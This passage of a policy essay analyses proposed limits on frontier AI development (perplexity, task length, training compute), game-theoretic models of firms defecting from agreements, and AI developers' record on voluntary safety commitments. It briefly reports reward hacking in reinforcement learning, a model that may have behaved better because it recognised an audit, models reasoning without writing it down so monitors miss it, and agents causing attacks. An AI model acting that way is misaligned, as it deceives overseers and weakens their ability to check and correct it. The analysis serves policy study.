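In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would need only two and a half to four months to get from its unreleased model to Pachocki's range. Members who wanted a limit above that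 range would have very little time to agree on one.

They would first have to make their scores comparable. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If another model gave the text in the example the same overall probability of 1/256, but split it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2. It would appear as good as the better model, even though it predicted the text no better than the first. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are probably right. Taylor and McCoy propose one correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, and another is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

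The companies would also need a common test text. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which rivals would need to see to run the same test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI acknowledged its sample was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was partly an artefact of measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

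*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply to Pachocki's essay, published twelve days later. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

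| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz adds that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models had nearly the same loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released in those years.

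This is a conclusive argument against using perplexity alone. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which was to base limits on perplexity "and other measurements". He also concedes in his essay that perplexity does not account for advances outside pretraining.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily game the measure. A lower score indicates a stronger model, so a member would cheat by raising its score. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a model that assigns the letter Z zero probability and so never uses it. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's examples are harder to spot. A developer could change how the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test data. Each would raise the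 loss without weakening the finished model much. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by cheating this way. With a capability index, a developer could get a worse score only by making a worse product or lying about it.

That last point holds for products but is weaker for the models a developer keeps for its own research, because no customer will compare those models with the reported score. A limit on recursive self-improvement most needs to cover these internal models.

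Auditors could catch some of this cheating. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model extra training to bring out any abilities its developer had hidden. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses, but admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which would change what its perplexity measures.

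The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. A company that had reached the limit could train a smaller model with much more reinforcement learning. This could produce an agent that pursues its score regardless of what the score leaves out, which is the kind of agent that supporters of bounded agents want to avoid.

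Kaplan's evidence that stronger pretraining makes alignment easier is suggestive at best. Anthropic gave four models an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But this is a small difference across four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. Better pretraining also lets models do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

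Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would still be worth having, though less so than other ways of slowing down. They think reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also warn of an overhang, in which developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them and could catch up quickly if the limit were relaxed or someone broke it.

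Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly proposes tracking how much of model development AI does. Several measures are harder to game than one, but members would have to decide what happens when a developer crosses some thresholds and not others. If crossing any one threshold stops a developer, the strictest measure becomes the limit, but if a developer is stopped only after crossing all of them, it can avoid the limit by gaming the easiest one.

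### Task length and training compute

METR also measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Testers record how long each task takes a human professional, then find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A limit of eight hours on this scale would be easier to explain to a legislature than a log-perplexity of 0.7. The measure also reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, because testers use the finished agent.

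METR's task lengths measure how long a task takes a human professional, so a limit on them is different from a limit on autonomy. The two are easy to confuse, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* even includes the task lengths in its table of autonomy scales, from a few minutes up to a day. An agent might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or spend a week on a five-minute one, with or without a person approving each step.

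The measure also becomes less reliable as models improve. To measure an agent that can do a month's work, testers need tasks that take longer than a month, and have to pay people to attempt them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A limit higher than the available tests can measure could not be enforced. A member could also make its agent seem less capable by giving it poor tools or too little time, so the testers would have to be free to set it up themselves.

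Laws have usually set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心. Auditors can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, without testing the model, so a developer can't make a large cluster look small by altering a test.

Compute is no longer a good guide to capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run exceeding that number. Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the legal threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more models, but better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated.

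Developers can also do much of the computation outside the training that gets counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the usual count covers pretraining and post-training, but often omits the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a large model whose abilities a smaller one then copies. A member could use 10²⁷ operations to train the larger model and report only the compute used to train the smaller one.

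Counting all the computing power a company uses to improve its models avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects and that experts can apply without much disagreement. Counting everything a company does would meet both criteria, but it would leave no separate allowance for safety research or for serving customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some kinds of work and, in doubtful cases, would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

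The same preference would help with the clause on purchasing agents. A list of actions that need approval will always omit something, and Birch will find it. If the clause instead requires approval for every commitment except those listed, a member that wants another exception has to make the case for it.

### Who could write the definition

Members could write these definitions themselves, or take them from a standards body. Several such bodies have begun work on agents.

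The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to make agents secure and able to work with one another. A month earlier, it had asked the public how to secure agents, including how to constrain and monitor what they can access. This comes close to a limit on permissions. But the request was mainly about security threats, such as attackers taking control of an agent, whereas Birch's agent annoys suppliers while working as Birch intended.

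NIST has also proposed work on identity and authorisation, which would let a computer system check which agent is contacting it and what the agent's owner has allowed it to do. This could be very useful to Alder, because if agents carried their permissions in a common format, a supplier's system could refuse any order over $20,000 that lacked a human signature. The members would still have to agree on the $20,000 limit, because NIST would supply only the format.

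The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, mainly works on interoperability. It began with three projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data; OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents; and goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. All three make agents easier to build or connect, but none limits how much an agent does unsupervised. The foundation's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so it already brings together many of the companies that an agreement would need. But it would be an awkward place to write the limit, because those companies might prefer a loose one.

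The closest standards on autonomy come from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Their 2022 vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, grades systems from no automation up to autonomy. A 2024 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers how to design automated AI systems so that people can control them, including how control passes from the system to a person. People drafting a contract could take its terms from ISO/IEC 22989 and use ISO/IEC TS 8200 to define a working handover. Neither document limits how much an agent may do before a person steps in.

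New international standards also tend to take years, while OpenAI's loss could reach Pachocki's range within months. Members in a hurry would probably have to write the first definition themselves and offer it to a standards body later. By then, their products would already depend on its wording.

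## Working out who gains by defecting

Suppose Alder and Birch have both signed the clause requiring a person to approve large orders. Birch's managers may wonder how much they would earn by quietly letting their agent buy without approval, how long they could do so before Alder found out, and how much they would earn afterward. Anyone drafting the agreement has to make the same estimates, because a member that expects to gain overall has a reason to defect.

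### A payoff table for two firms

The table shows each firm's quarterly profit in millions of dollars, with Alder's first. The numbers are invented and leave out accidents for now.

| | Birch complies | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder complies** | 10, 10 | 3, 16 |
| **Alder defects** | 16, 3 | 6, 6 |

If Birch alone drops the approval step, it takes many of Alder's customers and earns 16. If both drop it, they divide the market as before but spend so much trying to outdo each other that each earns only 6. Any single quarter is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

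Over many quarters, Alder can respond to a breach, and we assume it drops the limit for good once it discovers one. Each quarter, a firm earns c = 10 when both comply, while a defector earns d = 16 before detection and p = 6 after the agreement collapses. L is the detection lag in quarters, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due next quarter.

A firm that always complies earns c every quarter, which is worth c/(1 − δ) today. A defector earns d for L quarters and p from then on, which is worth

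[d(1 − δ^L) + p·δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as profitable when c ≥ d(1 − δ^L) + p·δ^L, or, rearranged,

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The right-hand side is what the defector gains each quarter before detection, divided by what it loses each quarter when its profit falls from d to p. Here the ratio is 6/10, or 0.6. If δ is 0.9, then δ⁴ is 0.656 and δ⁵ is 0.590, so Alder has to discover the breach within four quarters. Complying forever is worth 100, while cheating is worth 94 if it lasts four quarters and 101 if it lasts five.

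The answer depends heavily on δ. At 0.9 a quarter, a dollar due in a year is worth only 66 cents today, which is a very steep discount for a large company. At 0.975, a discount of roughly 10% a year, the agreement could survive a lag of 20 quarters. But if the firm also sees a one-in-ten chance each quarter of a breakthrough that would make the agreement irrelevant, its effective δ falls to about 0.88 and the longest safe lag drops to three quarters. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, similarly point out that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, in which firms have less reason to cooperate.

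The condition also fails if an early lead lasts. Suppose Birch uses its secret quarters to sign long contracts, and still earns 11 a quarter after Alder has dropped the limit too. Birch then earns more than 10 in every quarter. The right-hand side is now 6/5, which δ^L can't reach because it is never more than 1. Patience doesn't help when p is at least c, because a patient firm cares more about the later quarters, when it is still ahead. Faster detection would help only if it came before the lead formed.

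An approval rule is easier to sustain than a limit on pace. Alder can test Birch's agent by posing as a customer, and if Birch has cheated, many of its new customers can switch back. A secret training run is harder to detect because it happens inside the company. The resulting model can also help build the next one, so the company's lead may grow.

### When an accident would cost more than cheating gains

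Now suppose that an agent buying without approval could cause a scandal that makes customers stop trusting all purchasing agents. The expected cost to each firm is 7 a quarter. One such agent creates the whole risk, and a second adds no further risk.

| | Birch complies | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder complies** | 10, 10 | −4, 9 |
| **Alder defects** | 9, −4 | −1, −1 |

A firm that defects alone now earns 9, so Birch would comply even if Alder could never catch it. But if Alder expects Birch to defect, Alder does better by defecting too, because it loses 1 instead of 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Neither firm is tempted to defect if it trusts the other to comply, but each needs to be confident that the other will.

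The game changed because the accident's expected cost, 7, is more than the 6 that a firm gains by defecting alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reported a similar result for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. In their model, restraint becomes stable when the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accepts this for firms that have not started racing, but argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe will not stop a race already under way, because the catastrophe would hit a firm whether it waits or deploys, so its cost cancels out of the decision.

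The right-hand column of the two tables shows the same cancellation. If Birch is already defecting, Alder gains 3 by defecting too, with or without the accident. Alder would make the same choice whether the harm from the accident were 7 or 7,000. So a shared danger can protect an agreement that firms already trust, but it does little to start one between firms that are racing.

Tan's remedies are to make each firm liable for the harm it causes and to share the winner's prize. In the example, if each firm paid only for its own accidents and Birch defected, Alder would earn 3 by complying and lose 1 by defecting. Alder would comply whatever Birch did, and the two firms would hardly need an agreement.

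Tan's result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the runner-up gets almost nothing, which might be true of AGI but is clearly false of office equipment. The second is that a firm adds no danger by joining the race. If a second unbounded agent doubled the expected cost to 14, Alder would lose 8 by joining and only 4 by holding back. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. But Axios reported that Altman said the July attacks by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause training. This is some evidence against the prediction, though one firm's temporary pause doesn't show that the race as a whole slowed.

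A cost can help even if it is too small to remove the temptation to defect. If the expected cost is 4, a lone defector earns 12 and both firms earn 2 after a collapse. Cheating still pays at first, but the longest safe lag rises from four quarters to fifteen.

Nobody knows the real cost of an accident. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, includes sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. Two members of an agreement might choose very different values. If Alder puts the accident cost at 7 and Birch puts it at 4, Alder sees an assurance game, while Birch expects to profit by defecting.

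A firm may also ignore a loss that comes late. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game, tested on people and language models, in which a company chooses between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe work moves it forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5, and unsafe work earns more in every round. But each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything when the race ends, after nine rounds on average. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales is in a similar position, and may have left the firm before an accident happens.

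### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, identify five conditions that make firms more likely to cooperate. Four of them correspond to Alder's payoffs in the second table:

1. High trust: each firm thinks the other will probably comply.
2. Shared upside: both gain a lot if both comply (10).
3. Low exposure: a firm loses little if it complies and the other defects (−4).
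4. Low advantage: a firm gains little by defecting against one that complies (9).
5. Shared downside: both do badly if both defect (−1).

The payoffs determine how much trust the firms need. Let t be the probability, in Alder's view, that Birch will comply. Alder should comply if

10t − 4(1 − t) ≥ 9t − 1(1 − t),

which means that t must be at least 75%. Improving any one of the four payoffs by 2 lowers this to 50%. The drafters could, for example, raise the 10 to 12 by finding customers who pay extra for a certified agent, or raise the −4 to −2 by letting a member suspend the limit as soon as a rival breaks it. In the first table no value of t is high enough, because defecting pays better against either choice.

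Askell and colleagues add that when a firm visibly trusts or loses trust in its rival, it gives the rival a reason to do the same, so trust can build on itself or unravel. They also admit that their model is too simple, since real firms can comply partly or defect unintentionally.

AI leaders sometimes talk as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence, because a firm that planned to cheat would say the same thing.

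*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes that exchange and models the problem behind it. In the model, two firms each advance until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, because the first to stop would fall behind and remain in danger while its rival carried on.

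In the next version of the model, each firm can suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Both firms race to disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection removes this problem, because a firm that stops can then count on a prompt response. A coordinated start date might avoid the problem altogether, since neither firm would have to stop first.

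### More rivals and more information

Real agreements would have more than two members, and each would know something about the others' abilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

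If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. Safety falls as the number of teams, n, rises because a team in a crowded race will probably lose, so the extra danger it creates will probably never matter. Cutting corners still gives it the same advantage however many teams there are.

The following risks of disaster come from putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas.

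| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters far more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ = 10, the risk falls from about 1.3% for two teams to 0.5% for five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

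The finding about knowledge, which looks awkward for an agreement that relies on audits, depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show this in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by letting luck play a part in a race between two states. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, controls how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In their illustration, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6, the level at which a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that level, the benefit of discovering that one state is far ahead, so that neither needs to gamble, outweighs the danger of discovering that the two are close.

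Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4.

This later result is more useful for judging AI agreements, because research involves a lot of luck. But neither model includes an agreement. Knowing a rival's capability is also different from knowing whether the rival has kept a promise. An auditor could tell Alder that Birch's agent still asks for approval without revealing how good the agent is. The drafters could therefore share evidence of compliance freely and be more careful with capability scores, at least among members that have similar capabilities.

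Recent work mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to harm it more than benefit it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Breaches are also easier to notice when there are few firms, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), although the firms still have to pay to verify each deal.

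Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to more caution leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Anthropic took the opposite view in June, writing that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the deliberation it wanted. Felstead agrees in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), and notes that no laboratory paused when an open letter asked all of them to in 2023. The response to the letter shows only that public appeals had no effect, since no firm made the kind of commitment the model assumes.

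### The detection lag in a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the published model closest to the compliance condition. In this model, two firms can slow down, stop and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

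Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ an average of the disaster risk during a race. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium of the main model, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race unconditionally. Between these two thresholds, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. This middle range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

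The economists then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a lag L. When the risk is in the middle range and has a ceiling below (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if L is no longer than some limit L*. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag builds a lead of L(1 − g), and its rival can never close that gap because both have the same top speed.

In the simple payoff table, the agreement would fail if a lead kept p above c. In this model, the agreement can survive even a permanent lead, because discovery of the cheating starts a race, and the growing risk of disaster lowers the value of the cheat's future profits. If that risk is high, firms can keep to a safe pace however long cheating goes undiscovered, but if it is low, the agreement fails even when cheating is discovered quickly. Letting outside evaluators see internal models would shorten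 the delay before discovery.

### Leaders, followers and open models

A leader has the most to lose if an agreement collapses, but it may also lose its lead by staying in. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up, and the leader eventually waits for it. The leader accepts this only if safety is not too far behind, and otherwise prefers to keep its lead and run the risk. A capability cap lets rivals catch up, so it gives the leader more reason to leave than a uniform slowdown does. An approval rule threatens the lead less, because a firm with the best model may keep most of its customers even if every order takes an extra hour.

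A close follower is usually more tempted to defect, since a few months of secret defection could put it in first place. If being first raises d from 16 to 20, the longest safe detection lag in the invented example falls from four quarters to three. The lead may also last, and then no lag is safe. If Amodei is right that only a few months separate the American developers, a follower could take the lead within a detection lag of even one quarter. There are several such followers at the frontier.

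A laggard has little to lose by defecting. If it earns 5 a quarter both under the agreement and after a collapse, p equals c and it will defect for any temporary gain. This may not matter much in a race for capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. That finding does not extend to purchasing agents, because a firm with a mediocre model can drop its approval step tomorrow and start taking Alder's customers. An agreement on agent design therefore has to account for small firms, which an agreement on pace could safely leave out.

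An open-weight developer publishes the trained parameters of its model so that others can run and modify it. If it releases a model above an agreed cap, everyone knows the same day, but nobody can recall the copies. A developer that makes its money from cloud services or chips may also lose very little if the agreement collapses.

The developer might not be in breach of an approval rule, because it could sell no agents itself while thousands of other people downloaded its model and built agents that never ask for approval. The other members would lose customers to these agents but have no one to accuse of breaking the agreement. The drafters would have to decide whether the rule covers people who build on a member's model, and how to treat developers that never sign.

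### Leaving, cheating and using loopholes

A member can defect by openly leaving the agreement, secretly breaking the rule, or following the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The compliance condition yields a different result for each.

If Birch announces that it is leaving, Alder can respond at once, so L is zero and the condition reduces to c ≥ p. In the first table, Birch would give up 10 a quarter to earn 6, so it stays. It leaves only if it expects to do better in open competition, perhaps because it has just built a much stronger model. An agreement that has held for two years could therefore lose a member within a week even if nobody cheats.

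For a secret breach, L depends on how members look for it. The example so far assumes that Alder discovers the breach after a fixed time. If an inspector instead has a fixed chance of finding it at the end of each quarter, then with the original numbers a chance of one in six is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. The average wait is then six quarters, longer than the four that Birch's managers could count on with a fixed lag. Random inspection can deter them despite the longer average wait because they might be caught in the first quarter, when the lost profits are worth most.

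Exploiting a loophole usually earns a firm less than outright cheating but can last much longer. Suppose the agreement requires approval for an agent's orders but doesn't require the approver to be human. Birch has a second agent approve the first one's orders and earns 12 a quarter. This would not be worth doing if the other members treated it as a breach within ten quarters. But Birch has broken no rule, so they may never be able to, and it keeps earning 12. Alder's obvious response is to do the same, which would leave both firms complying with the agreement without any human approving their orders.

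## How AI developers have kept earlier commitments

If the payoff tables are roughly right, AI developers can be expected to keep promises that are easy to keep or that help sell their products, and to neglect those that are burdensome and hard for anyone else to check. Developers have made several sets of public promises since 2023, and their record mostly fits this pattern. The main exception is OpenAI, which twice stopped training its best models in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

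### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four promises covered labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models can do, studying risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

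The July text applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that the promises did not cover. The September text used the company's own best model as the baseline. Amodei's waiting period leaves open which of these baselines to use. The White House set no penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance. There was therefore no fixed time within which a violation would be detected, and no company had promised to respond if a rival broke its word.

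In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

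The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. Many of them got full marks without doing anything, because they made no audio or image models, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%. The worst area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. Only five companies scored anything, and none scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21%.)

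The individual indicators fit the incentive analysis fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme. Rewards for reporting flaws fit less well, because they cost little and are public by nature, yet eight companies scored zero on that promise.

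These scores could be too low because they measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so scores zero, and it may have good security reasons for saying nothing. The scores could also be too high because the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step, even when the company did other things that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, since companies might have done the same without them.

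Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership might help companies keep their promises, but the members are also among the largest developers, and one of the 30 points went largely to forum members.

In 117 of 480 cases, about a quarter, the two scorers initially disagreed about whether a company had kept its word, partly because the promises were so vague. Alder and Birch would probably disagree more often because, unlike the researchers, they would have a stake in the answer. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, and that companies publish a report on their actions, perhaps six months after signing.

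### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American developers, Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

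Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and most leading developers have, though some were late. xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version. By the end of 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the twenty signatories.

The promise to stop is much harder to check because each company sets its own threshold, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The Seoul text created no body to review those decisions and no penalty for getting them wrong. It also left each company to write its own exceptions, and three of the leading developers wrote exceptions that depend on what their rivals do.

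### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed of these clauses. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer, sharing information to prove it.

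Suppose Alder adopts this clause for its $20,000 approval threshold. If Birch raises its threshold to $200,000, Alder can raise its own to $190,000 and still claim to be the more careful firm. If Birch then goes to $500,000, Alder can go to $490,000. The clause keeps Alder's threshold below Birch's but doesn't stop either from rising, and it doesn't require Alder to lower its threshold again if Birch does.

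The condition about overall risk also constrains developers less than it appears to. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little danger, so a developer can often truthfully say that its own contribution is small. Tan's argument that a shared catastrophe won't stop a race already under way follows the same reasoning. In OpenAI's ordinary safety reviews, the internal group that judges whether safeguards are sufficient also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. That part of the framework does not repeat the three conditions.

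Still, the clause has some merit because OpenAI's rivals learn immediately if it announces that it is relaxing a safeguard, but not if it quietly stops complying. The threat to match a rival could also deter the rival from moving first, as Alder's response does in the repeated game. But this deterrent works best when both firms have promised something, and OpenAI's rivals are not parties to its framework.

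Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, has a looser exception. It recommends its safeguards for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It has no equivalent to OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version, released in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to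 acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop unilaterally. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and placed many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic still said it would delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if it had a significant lead and considered the risk of catastrophe serious. It also promised to report publicly and regularly on the risks from its models.

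Anthropic's reason was that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. It added that a company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or other developers. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

This is probably the clearest case of a developer dropping a limit for the reason the payoff tables suggest. Anthropic did it openly, and no rival had promised anything in return, so there was no agreement to collapse. Anthropic still acted alone later that year, with its 14-day wait and its six-week delay to pretraining. Both are much smaller commitments than a promise to stop for as long as safety requires.

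### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls:

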